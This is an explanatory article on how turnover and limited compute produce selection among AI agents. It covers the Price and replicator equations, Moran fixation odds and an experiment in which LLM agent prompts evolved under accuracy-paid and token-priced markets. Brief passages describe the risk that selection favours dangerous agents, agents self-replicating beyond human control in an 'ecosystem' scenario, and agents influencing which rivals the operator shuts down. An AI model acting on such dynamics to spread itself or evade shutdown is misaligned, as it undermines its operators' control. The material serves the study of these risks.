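# Selection in populations of AI agents under turnover and limited resources

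## What is selection in a population of AI agents?

Selection is change in the make-up of a population that happens because some kinds of members leave more descendants than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it applies to any population whose members differ, disappear and leave copies. AI agents can form such a population. An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, now usually a large language model, works through a task over many steps, often with tools and a budget. Engineers deliberately breed agents to get better ones, and researchers disagree about whether agents in commercial use already evolve without anyone intending it.

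In a simple example, twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for pay and share one budget for computing time. They all run on the same language model and differ only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any question. Ten prompts ask for full working and ten ask for the bare answer. After each round, the operator shuts down the two agents that earned least and starts two new ones, using prompts that a language model has slightly rewritten from those of two of the best earners. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations much like this one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. If computing time costs more than wrong answers do, the bare-answer agents earn more and the population fills up with them, although no agent changes its own instructions.

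A variant is the set of agents that share an inherited trait, here a style of prompt. A lineage is an agent and all its descendants. Turnover is the share of the population that the operator replaces per step, here two in twenty, or 10%. The fitness of a variant is the expected number of copies or descendants that each of its agents contributes to the next step, counting the agent itself if it survives. Suppose that each step removes, on average, 0.2 bare-answer agents and 1.8 others, and that 1.6 of the two replacements descend from bare-answer agents and keep the trait. Ten bare-answer agents then become 10 − 0.2 + 1.6 = 11.4, a fitness of 1.14, and the other ten become 10 − 1.8 + 0.4 = 8.6, a fitness of 0.86.

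### The three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies these principles to AI as variation, retention and differential fitness to argue that selection will favour dangerous agents. The principles are more commonly called variation, heredity and differential propagation.

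In the twenty-agent case, removing any one of the conditions changes the outcome. If all twenty prompts were identical and copied exactly, replacing agents would never change the prompts in the population. If every new agent started from one fixed template instead of inheriting from a parent, shutting down the poor earners would still raise the survivors' average earnings, but no improvement would build on an earlier one. If the operator chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy, the mix of styles would drift without favouring either one.

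Lewontin's wording of the heredity condition is slightly too strict. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that a trait can spread even when fitness itself is not heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage. Similarly, bare-answer prompts that earned well in one round have already spread by the time the operator changes the prices. The heredity condition should therefore require copies to inherit the trait, but not its advantage. Godfrey-Smith also requires that differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

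Selection can occur without scarcity and without blind, random variation. A shared budget turns one variant's gain into another's loss, but Lewontin notes that selection also occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith allows variation to be biased towards improvement, and sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. The theory therefore still applies when a language model rewrites prompts with a goal in view, though selection may explain less of the outcome when the rewriting itself produces much of the improvement.

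### What an agent can inherit

A new animal gets its genes and its body together. With AI agents, we have to specify which part of an agent is inherited, because that determines what counts as a birth or a death.

| Inherited part | Birth | Death | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training | A copy of the weights, usually altered by noise or further training, goes into use | Deletion of the weights, or the end of the last agent running on them | The model that supplied the weights, or several models after a merge |
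| System prompt | A new agent starts on a copied or rewritten prompt | Shutdown of the agent | The agent whose prompt served as the source |
| Scaffold code, the program around the model that runs its tools and steps | A modified version of the program goes into use | Withdrawal of that version | The version before the modification |
| Memory, such as stored notes and records of past tasks | A new agent starts with some or all of another's notes | Erasure of the notes, or shutdown with no copy left | The agent that supplied the notes |
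| Strategy, a rule of conduct such as returning favours | An agent takes up the rule, with or without a new agent starting | The agent drops the rule or shuts down | The agent that it imitated or took advice from |

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give a similar list and add tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model). They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for such parts. One agent can have several of these parts, each with a different parent, as when an operator gives a new model an old prompt. Inheritance can also be partial. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a simulated world of cells controlled by neural networks, two of the three inheritance schemes pass on most of a parent's weights but draw one block afresh at every birth.

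Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator passes on its structure in copies. An interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, interacts as a whole with its environment, which causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In the twenty-agent case, the prompt is the replicator and the running agent is the interactor. Shutting down an agent removes the interactor, but its prompt may survive on a disk and, unlike most dead animals, still be used as a parent years later.

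Hendrycks counts even loose copying as retention, including imitation and training a new model from scratch on a predecessor's data and architecture. This is defensible, but the condition explains little because almost anything meets it. Godfrey-Smith offers a usable test, which requires parent and offspring to resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do. Researchers could apply it to agents by comparing each new agent's conduct with that of its parent and with that of a random member of the parent's generation.

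### Learning, drift and mutation bias

A population's average behaviour can change for reasons other than selection, and a graph of the average looks much the same in each case. The Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith discusses at length, takes the change apart:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is each agent's value for some trait, say 1 for bare answers and 0 for full working, and Z̄ is the population average. The number w is the agent's number of descendants divided by the population mean. The covariance is positive when agents with high Z leave more descendants. With the fitness figures above, it is 0.07, which is the rise in the bare-answer share from 50% to 57%. The last term is the average difference in Z between an agent and its descendants, with more weight given to agents that have more descendants.

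Learning within one agent belongs in that last term, if a surviving agent counts as its own descendant. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe the same split for a population of two lineages. If one lineage makes up a share q of the agents and shows some behaviour with probability f₁, and the other shows it with probability f₂, the average is qf₁ + (1 − q)f₂. With f₁ = 0.9, f₂ = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the average is 0.60. Selection that raises q to 0.8 increases it to 0.78, and so does learning that raises f₂ to 0.66 while each lineage keeps its share. When agents pass on what they learn, both processes run at once, and in Lo and Zhao's model learning gradually removes the difference between lineages that selection acts on. Some designs avoid confusing the two processes by ruling out learning. In the usual genetic algorithm for neural networks, as Midler and Vazquez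 (2026) describe it, each generation consists of noisy copies of the best performers, and all the optimisation comes from selection.

The last term also includes bias in the mutation operator, which is whatever produces the altered copies. If a language model that rewrites prompts tends to add a sentence about checking one's work, prompts will become more careful each round even if care brings no advantage. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this kind of bias by having language models rewrite small programs hundreds of times in succession. They accepted every valid result, so that nothing favoured one program over another. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional operator that swaps random branches of the program showed no comparable narrowing. When a population loses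 variety with a language model as its mutation operator, the operator alone may therefore be the cause.

Bias can hide selection as well as imitate it. Godfrey-Smith gives a numerical example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which fitter individuals have more offspring, but offspring tend to fall short of their parents. The two effects cancel exactly and the population stays the same, so a lack of change doesn't prove that selection is absent.

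Drift is change caused by chance in which agents the operator removes or copies. It is harder to separate from selection because the Price equation includes both in the covariance term. In a population of twenty, the agents that happen to be copied will often share a trait that had nothing to do with their being copied. If the operator chooses at random which agents to remove and copy, and the copies are exact, all twenty agents will eventually descend from one founder, and each founder is equally likely to be the one. A variant that begins with a single agent therefore has a one in twenty chance of reaching fixation, the point at which every member carries it, even if it has no advantage. Lineages also disappear quickly: when Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, an average of only 6.7 of twenty founding lineages were left after 25 rounds. While selection acts on some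 traits, drift still affects the others, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports this for stored stories and facts.

Distinguishing selection from drift depends on whether differences in the trait helped cause the differences in reproduction. A record of births and deaths alone is not enough to establish this. Godfrey-Smith objects to defining drift as the gap between expected and actual numbers of descendants, because an outcome can match the expected value by accident.

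### The neutral control

An experimenter can test for selection with a neutral control, a second set of populations with the same copying and mutation operator, but in which agents are removed and chosen as parents at random. Drift and mutation bias still operate in these populations, but selection does not. Repeated runs help distinguish drift from mutation bias, because drift pushes runs in different directions and tends to average out, while a biased operator pushes them all the same way. If, across enough runs, the populations under selection end up different from the neutral ones, selection is the likely cause. The comparison has to be between runs rather than individual agents, because agents with a recent common ancestor are not independent observations.

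The neutral control must have the same turnover as the population it is meant to match, because each replacement sends one more prompt through the mutation operator, and higher turnover therefore adds more bias and drift. Agents that can learn must receive the same feedback in both conditions, or learning will be mistaken for selection. Even a well-matched control gives only an approximate baseline, because the operator may alter the prompts favoured by selection differently from those in the neutral runs.

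A neutral control also cannot identify the trait that selection acts on. If the bare-answer prompts happen to address the user politely, politeness will spread with them and beat its neutral baseline, even though it adds nothing to earnings. Biologists call this hitchhiking. To detect it, the experimenter has to change the politeness of a prompt while leaving the rest alone, and see whether earnings change.

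### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose that control. The twenty agents are in a breeder scenario, since the operator writes the rules and makes every copy. If the agents could rent their own servers and start their own copies, they would be close to an ecosystem scenario.

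### Three meanings of "stable"

People who ask whether such a population settles down may mean any of three things. One is a stable population size, which means that the number of running agents stays constant. In the twenty-agent case, the operator fills every vacancy, so the size stays constant even while one variant is wiping out the other.

The mix of variants in a population can stay constant while selection is acting on it. Suppose that agents with prompts of medium length earn the most, but that rewriting those prompts produces some short ones and some long ones. Selection removes short and long prompts and the mutation operator restores them, so each round may begin with much the same mix as the last, even though agents still enter and leave at the full rate of turnover. Godfrey-Smith describes a biological version, in which individuals of intermediate height are the fittest, yet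 every generation has the same proportions of short, intermediate and tall individuals.

A population's overall behaviour is stable when measures of the whole, such as its average accuracy or its spending, stay constant. The mix can still change, for example when one prompt replaces another that is worded differently but leads to the same conduct. Behaviour can also change while the mix stays the same. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population that consists of one poorly adapted lineage from beginning to end still reaches the best behaviour for its environment if its members learn and pass on what they have learned.

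## How do turnover and limited compute produce selection?

Suppose that an operator has N compute slots, each of which runs one agent. A variant's share, x, is the fraction of the slots that it holds. If slots were unlimited, each agent of variant i would leave wᵢ agents at the next step. The variant would grow from N·xᵢ agents to N·xᵢ·wᵢ, and the whole population from N to N·w̄, where w̄ is the mean fitness of all the agents. But only N agents fit, so every variant has to shrink by the same factor, w̄, and its new share is

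xᵢ′ = xᵢ·wᵢ / w̄

This is the discrete replicator equation. A variant gains slots when its fitness is above the mean and loses them when it is below. Dividing by w̄ accounts for the shortage of slots, so wᵢ/w̄ is the number of agents that each member of a variant leaves once the slots are full. This number always averages 1, as 1.14 and 0.86 do in the twenty-agent case.

Variants still compete for shares of the population when compute increases. If the operator adds slots and fills them in the same proportions, every variant grows by the same factor, so the shares are the same as they would have been without the extra slots. Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that resource limits may change the size of a population, but its proportions depend only on fitness and mutation. A variant can therefore lose share while its numbers grow. If it grows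 by 10% per step and the whole population grows by 20%, its share shrinks by about 8% per step. This reasoning assumes that the ratios between variants' fitnesses stay the same as the population grows, but some forms of competition change those ratios.

### Turnover sets the speed

Suppose variant B has a fitness of 1.1 and holds 10% of the slots, while all other agents have a fitness of 1.0. The mean fitness is 1.01, so B's share after one step is 0.1 × 1.1 / 1.01, or 10.9%. The ratio of B's share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, because the mean cancels out. This ratio starts at 1 to 9, so it has to grow ninefold before B holds half the slots. That takes about 23 steps, since 1.1^23 is about 9.

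That calculation assumes that the operator clears and refills every slot at every step. Suppose instead that the operator clears a random fraction τ of the slots, the turnover, and refills only those in proportion to share times fitness:

xᵢ′ = (1 − τ)·xᵢ + τ·xᵢ·wᵢ / w̄

With a turnover of 10%, B's odds grow by only about 1% per step, and B needs about 226 steps to reach half.

| Turnover per step | Steps until B holds half the slots | Replacements per slot by then |
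|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | 23 |
| 10% | 226 | 22.6 |
| 1% | 2,260 | 22.6 |

The turnover rate determines how fast selection happens but hardly affects how many replacements it takes. If each step is a day, a change that takes just over three weeks when an operator replaces every agent at each step would take about six years if the operator replaced only 1% of them.

How fast a variant spreads also depends on how common it already is. With full replacement, B gains 0.9 percentage points in a step when it holds 10% of the slots, and 2.4 points when it holds half. A variant with the same advantage that starts as one agent in a million needs about 145 steps to reach half. It holds less than 10% for the first 122 of those steps, so someone who watches only the common variants would miss it for most of that time.

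### The Price equation, term by term

The replicator equation follows the shares of variants. The Price equation, which separated selection from learning and mutation bias above, follows the average of a measured trait, such as the computing time that agents spend per answer. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) derives it from the change in that average. Let z be a variant's trait value and z′ the average value among its descendants. The population average goes from Σx·z to Σx′·z′, and the difference splits into a part that comes from changed shares and a part that comes from changed trait values:

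Δz̄ = Σ(x′ − x)·z + Σx′·(z′ − z)

Putting x·w/w̄ in place of x′ gives the earlier form, except that w is now fitness before division by the mean:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by a slope, which is the extra fitness that goes with one more unit of the trait. A trait therefore responds weakly to selection if it makes little difference to fitness, or if nearly all agents already have the same value. If z is 1 for B and 0 for the rest, the slope is 0.1 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing their product by the mean fitness, 1.01, gives 0.0089, which is B's rise from 10% to 10.9%.

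E(w·Δz)/w̄ is the transmission term, which is zero when descendants match their parents exactly. Suppose a language model rewrites every prompt and removes B's trait from 5% of B's descendants. The term is then −0.05 × 0.109, or about −0.0054, and B's share rises by 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.89. If the rewriting removes the trait from 10% of them, B's share falls by 0.2 percentage points, although B is still the fittest variant.

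*The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (2023) contains an accidental case of biased transmission. The researchers simulated agents that inherit a few numerical traits. They meant mutation to add a small random amount to a trait, but a programming error made it set the value to 1.0 every time. They had to rerun the simulation with the intended operator to learn that nearly all the results still held.

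The Price equation assumes almost nothing about causes. It is an identity that holds for any two populations, as long as we know which members of the later one descend from which members of the earlier one. A model merged from two parents counts as partly descended from each. An agent the operator writes from scratch has no parent, so the equation needs an extra term to include it. Frank simplifies an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that does this. He multiplies the selection and transmission terms by 1 − p, where p is the newcomers' share of the new population, and then adds p times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old population's average.

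The equation is general, but it covers only a single step. Predicting the next step requires the new fitness values and the new differences between parents and copies. The equation provides neither, so a forecast also needs a model of where fitness comes from. Critics such as Nowak, Highfield and van Veelen dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank accepts the word, which he had used himself years earlier, but replies that an equivalent way of writing something can still reveal connections. For populations of agents, the equation is most useful for accounting for a run that has already finished.

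Frank also gives another way of dividing the same total:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

E(Δz) is the average change that the mutation operator makes across all agents, including those that leave no descendants. A neutral control estimates E(Δz), but the corresponding change in a population under selection is E(w·Δz)/w̄. The difference between the two is the error in the control's baseline.

### Fisher's theorem

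If the trait is fitness itself and copying is exact, the transmission term disappears and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

This is a discrete version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the statistician Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. Harris derives it this way. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls. In the example, it rises by 0.0009 in the first step and by about 0.0024 when B holds half the slots. It stops rising when B holds all of them, because no differences in fitness remain for selection to act on.

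When operators copy agents in proportion to their scores, adding the same number of points to every score slows selection, because the rate of change is divided by the mean score. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) reports the same rule for genetic algorithms, in which growth under such copying is proportional to the variance in fitness and inversely proportional to its mean. If the operator adds 10 points to every score, 1.1 against 1.0 becomes 11.1 against 11.0, and B needs about 243 steps to reach half the population instead of 23, although the agents have not changed. An agent with an exceptionally high score creates the opposite problem. *Evolutionary Computing* warns that such an agent can take over a population in a very short time.

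This form of Fisher's theorem assumes exact copying and a constant fitness for each variant. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) examines what happens when fitness depends on the make-up of the population. In its continuous-time model, a variant's share x changes at the rate x·(f − f̄), where f is the variant's growth rate and f̄ is the population mean. Mean fitness then changes at a rate equal to the variance in fitness plus a second term, which comes from changes in the fitness values themselves and can be negative.

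Mean fitness can fall under selection, as an invented example shows. Suppose that variant G floods a shared tool with requests, which helps G a little and slows everyone down. If G's share is g, let G's fitness be 1.5 − 0.4g and that of the other agents 1.4 − 0.4g. G is always fitter by 0.1, so it takes over, and mean fitness drops from 1.4 to 1.1. Baez proves that even in cases like this, the variance in fitness equals the square of a standard measure of how fast the shares are moving. Variance in fitness therefore guarantees that the shares change, but not that mean fitness rises. Even when mean fitness does rise, the agents have become better at gaining slots, which may not make them more useful to anyone.

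### Chance and the Moran process

The equations so far treat expected numbers as certain, while the Moran process includes chance. At each step, one agent is chosen to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces another agent chosen at random (Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak, 2026, *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*). The population size therefore stays constant, and the steps repeat until every agent belongs to the same variant.

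Let a variant have r times the fitness of the rest. Its numbers rise when one of its members reproduces and an agent of the other kind disappears, and they fall in the reverse case. However many members it has, a rise is exactly r times as likely as a fall. The variant is in the position of a gambler with one chip who plays a slightly favourable game until he has either nothing or all N chips. The probability that a single agent's variant reaches fixation is

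(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

For a neutral variant, with r = 1, it is 1/N, as in the earlier example of drift among twenty agents.

| Population | 10% disadvantage (r = 0.9) | Neutral (r = 1) | 10% advantage (r = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

In a population of 100, the better variant is nine times as likely as a neutral one to take over, but it still disappears in 91% of cases. Most of these losses happen early, with 48% of such variants vanishing the first time their numbers change. In a population of ten, chance has such a large effect that a variant with a 10% handicap is still more than half as likely as a neutral one to take over. A single run with ten agents is therefore weak evidence of which variant is better.

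A variant that starts with more copies is less likely to die out by chance. If B starts with 10 of 100 slots, it has a 61% chance of taking over, so the smooth rise that the replicator equation predicts would not happen in about two runs out of five. If B starts with 100 of 1,000 slots, the risk of losing it is below one in 10,000.

How the operator replaces agents also affects these odds. If the operator refills all 100 slots at once, drawing a parent for each in proportion to fitness, a single agent with a 10% advantage takes over with a probability of about 0.18 instead of 0.09, because random variation in how long agents survive no longer adds to random variation in how often they reproduce. The order of events within a step matters less. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) compares the usual order with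 one in which a random agent disappears first and the others then compete for its place. In the second order, a fit agent may disappear before it can reproduce. This adds noise and brings the fixation probability closer to 1/N, but the difference is negligible in a large population where any agent can replace any other.

### Selection by removal and selection by copying

Removal and copying can each produce selection without the other. Bankruptcy or deletion produces selection if it removes some variants more often than others, and an operator produces selection by choosing which agents to copy. According to *Evolutionary Computing*, the essential difference is that a parent can contribute many copies in one step, whereas in replacement an individual either stays or disappears.

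Selective removal spreads a rare variant much more slowly than selective copying can. Suppose an operator replaces 10 of 100 agents per step with copies of the survivors. If the only agent of one variant is safe from removal, but all 90 survivors are equally likely to be copied, its variant grows from 1 agent to an average of 1.11 in one step. If that agent also supplies all 10 copies, its variant grows to 11.

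Selection by removal still works when parents are chosen at random, because agents that last longer have more opportunities to reproduce. In *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009), for example, small groups of agents compete, the worst in each group disappears and the survivors reproduce at random. Liang and Brinkman (2022), in *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics*, instead let agents reproduce for a while and then remove agents at random until 500 are left. Variants with more offspring have more members when the cull begins, so they tend to have more afterwards. Randomising only removal, or only parentage, therefore doesn't produce a neutral control.

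Many designs combine selective copying with selective removal. In the simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), agents with different decision rules play games against one another, with a suggested population of 10,000. At each step, the simulation copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, favouring low earners. It also switches 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

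Removing the worst agents can narrow a population quickly even when every agent is equally likely to become a parent. Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, prove this for a test problem with two equally good solutions. Each individual is a string of zeros and ones, scored by how far its number of ones is from half the string's length, so the two best strings are the one with all zeros and the one with all ones. At each step, a random parent produces one mutated copy, and the worst individual in the population is removed. Descendants of either the mostly-zeros or the mostly-ones strings soon take over, and finding both solutions then takes exponentially long with high probability, for any population size up to a polynomial in the string's length.

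If each copy competes only with its own parent, the two sides can no longer displace each other. The chance of missing a given solution is then at most 1 in 2^N for a population of N agents, or about one in a million for a population of 20. How fast a population loses variety therefore depends partly on which agents compete for the same slot.

An agent that could influence whom its copies replace would have a further advantage. Pecho and colleagues study "replacers", whose offspring always take the place of a different type if one is available. In a population of 100, a single replacer with no reproductive advantage has about a 0.08 probability of taking over, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary neutral variant. Once replacers are established, the probability that a single ordinary individual's descendants displace them is exponentially small. In large populations with rare mutation, replacers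 can stay dominant even if they reproduce at little more than 37% of the normal rate. The model is about organisms, but the same arithmetic would apply to agents that can influence which others the operator shuts down.

### One shared resource or several

Fixed slots are a simplified form of a resource limit. In general, the carrying capacity depends on the supply of a resource and on how much each agent needs. In the simulation from *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, 100 units of resources arrive per round and each agent uses 0.01 units for upkeep. If agents used resources for nothing else, this supply could sustain at most 10,000 of them.

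Variants that use the same resource can have different carrying capacities. Suppose a computing budget can sustain 100 agents of variant A or 110 of variant B, because each B agent needs less compute. When 100 A agents share the budget, each has just enough to replace itself, but a newly arrived B agent has more than it needs and multiplies. As B spreads, the share per agent falls below what A needs, and A declines until only 110 B agents remain. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Doubling the budget doesn't prevent this, because B then grows to 220 agents and the share per agent is as small as before.

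The outcome can be different if the variants depend on partly separate resources, for example if one mainly needs graphics processors and the other mainly needs paid access to a database. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, use the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competing species, to derive the conditions for coexistence. Each agent of variant 1 multiplies at the rate

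r₁ + a₁₁·n₁ + a₁₂·n₂

and variant 2 has a matching equation. Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents, r₁ is the growth rate of variant 1 when it is rare and alone, and the a values are the effects of each additional agent, which are negative under competition.

Let r₁ be 1.1 and r₂ be 1.0, and let each agent lower its own variant's growth rate by 0.01. Alone, the variants reach 110 and 100 agents. If each agent also lowers the other variant's rate by 0.01, the variants fully share the resource and variant 1 excludes variant 2. If each agent lowers the other variant's rate by only 0.005, the two settle at 80 and 60 agents. Variants coexist in this model when each holds back its own growth more than the other's, after allowing for the difference in r.

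Tarnita and Traulsen also show where the replicator equation can mislead. Researchers often calculate fitness only from the payoffs that agents get from one another, and leave out how fast each variant would grow on its own. When population size is limited, this can lead them to predict the wrong winner. In one example, a variant dies out if its independent growth rate is the same as its rival's, but the two coexist if its rate is 1.5 times as high. The relative weight of independent growth and interaction depends on the total number of agents, so extra compute can change the variants' shares in such a population.

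Crowding had a similar effect in the simulations by Liang and Brinkman. Their agents move around a grid in which each site holds one agent, and the quality of the site alone determines how fast its occupant reproduces. Variants differ in how readily they leave sites of each quality. With 500 agents on 16,384 sites, the successful variants leave poor sites quickly and stay on the best ones. A variant's growth rate in isolation predicts the winner only at such low densities, because at higher densities agents get in one another's way. Over a range of intermediate densities, many variants coexist for a very long time, though Liang and Brinkman could not determine whether they do so permanently.

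### Selection with a constant total of energy

An evolutionary multi-agent system, a design from evolutionary computing, produces selection without a central procedure that ranks the agents or counts the slots. *Massively-concurrent Agent-based Evolutionary Computing* (Krzywicki, Turek and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which each agent carries a possible solution to an optimisation problem and an amount of "energy". When two agents meet and neither has enough energy to reproduce, the one with the better solution takes energy from the other. An agent with no energy disappears. An agent with more than 10 units reproduces, and the parents supply their offspring's energy, so the total stays constant.

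This constant total is enough to regulate the size of the population. If energy comes in whole units and the total is 1,000, there can never be more than 1,000 agents, because each needs at least one unit. The number also cannot stay far below 100, because the average agent would then have more than 10 units and agents would reproduce. The population can grow and shrink between these limits without anyone setting its size.

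Selection comes from the transfers, because a single resource controls both removal and copying. Suppose that an agent starts with 5 units, gains or loses one at each meeting, and reproduces when it reaches 11. Its chance of reaching 11 before 0 follows from the same gambler's ruin calculation as in the Moran process. The chance is 45% for an agent that wins half its meetings, 88% for one that wins 60%, and 8% for one that wins 40%. Repeated meetings thus turn moderate differences in quality into large differences in reproduction. As the population improves, winning becomes harder, and a solution that once won 60% of its meetings may later win only 40%.

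The energy limit would control the population's size just as well if a coin toss decided the outcome of every meeting, but the population's make-up would then change only through drift and mutation.

The selection pressure is gentler than under a central ranking. *Computing Agents for Decision Support Systems* (2014) attributes this to selection through separate encounters, in which losing energy only makes death more likely. A mediocre agent can last for a while by meeting worse ones, and generations overlap. Krzywicki and colleagues also divide the population into "islands", between which agents occasionally migrate. Agents compete only with others on their own island, which helps preserve diversity, much as separate resources do.

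Tests of the design used a standard mathematical problem with 100 variables and many misleading local optima. There were 30 runs of 15 minutes, with 12 islands. In one version, all agents on an island moved in step, and in the other, each acted at its own pace. With 12 processor cores and the faster of two programming languages, every run of the unsynchronised version had found the best solution by the twelfth minute. This version also needed far fewer reproductions than the synchronised one to reach a given quality. Both versions used the same energy rules, so the gain came from the timing of encounters. The runs show that local exchanges of a fixed resource can drive a population to the optimum of a hard problem without a central ranking.

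## What traits spread when agents are replaced according to their earnings?

In the energy-based systems, agents gained energy by having better solutions, so selection made the population better at its task. When pay depends on something other than the quality of the work, selection can make a population worse at it. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this with language-model agents that answered arithmetic questions in two simulated markets. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets, then rose to 94% in one and fell to 10% in the other.

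### Two payment rules

The twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they all received the same question, which asked for the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. Their only tool was for submitting an answer, so they had no calculator. The researchers had switched off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies, so any written working had to appear in the reply.

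Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 units for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, an agent paid 500 units for a wrong answer and nothing for the length of its reply. In the token market, it paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote and nothing for wrong answers.

The founders' prompts were rewrites of a single plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. The simulation removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, the simulation picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest average profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt for the new agent. The rewriting instruction invited changes to the prompt's structure, constraints and framing but did not mention money or performance. The new agent started with 1,000 units of its own.

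The researchers never told the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, how the market paid. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not learn from their results or plan around the rules. The payment rule could change the population only by determining which agents went bankrupt and which became parents.

In the neutral control, the simulation made no payments, removed two random agents per round and gave each replacement a random parent. An earlier experiment on cooperation, in which language-model agents played a donation game, had no such control. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times, using the same ten sets of questions for each condition.

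### What an agent needed to survive

An agent with accuracy a earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round in the accuracy market, so it breaks even at 80%. Each wrong answer cancels the profit from four correct ones. At the starting accuracy of 37%, an agent loses an average of 215 units per round, and three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a new agent.

In the token market, an agent that writes t tokens earns 100 − t units per round. The founders wrote an average of 309 tokens, so a typical founder lost 209 units per round, had 164 left after four rounds and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents could not afford to write out their working, however many correct answers it produced.

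By the last round, agents in the accuracy market were earning an average of 70 units per round. The average agent in the token market wrote 160 tokens and still lost 60 units per round. At that rate, a new agent goes bankrupt in its seventeenth round. The population survived because every replacement brought in another 1,000 units. At 1.99 replacements per round, new agents brought in almost as much as the 2,000 units the market paid for twenty answers.

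The total amount of money in this experiment was not fixed, so one agent's earnings never reduced another's pay. Agents competed only for the twenty places and for a position among the five most profitable. Bankruptcy depends on an agent's own balance, not on its rank. A founder that writes 130 tokens loses money in every round but still lasts all 25, so bankruptcy cannot favour an even briefer agent over it within a run, although the choice of parents can.

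### What the populations became

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per reply, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the last population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

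These figures are averages over ten runs. Every token-market run finished below every accuracy-market run on both accuracy and length.

The token market also lost its founding lineages fastest. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder. This never happened in the neutral control, which had nearly the same turnover. The accuracy market kept more lineages, probably partly because it replaced far fewer agents. The accuracy market also ranked parents less reliably. An agent that has answered one question correctly has a profit of 100 units per round, the maximum, so a lucky newcomer can rank level with an agent that has been right twenty times.

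Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues selected these fragments as illustrations, so they don't show how common each phrase was. None of the published fragments is an instruction to give wrong answers. The token-market prompts kept the model from writing out its working, and without it the model usually got the arithmetic wrong.

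### How much of the change was selection?

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, from 38% to 67%. The p-value for this rise, the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real trend, was 0.039. It became 0.117 after the researchers corrected for having run twelve tests, so the rise was not statistically significant. But with only ten runs, this is weak evidence that there was no real trend. Token use also rose, and Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that the rewriting model tends to produce prompts that call for more elaborate answers. Such a tendency would be mutation bias, which belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

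Comparing each market with the neutral control in the last round accounts for this bias. It also holds the questions constant, which matters because a run's accuracy in any round depends on a single question. Accuracy in the accuracy market ended 27 percentage points above the control, a little under half of its total rise of 57 points. In the token market it ended 57 points below the control, about twice its fall of 27 points, apparently because the bias there worked against selection.

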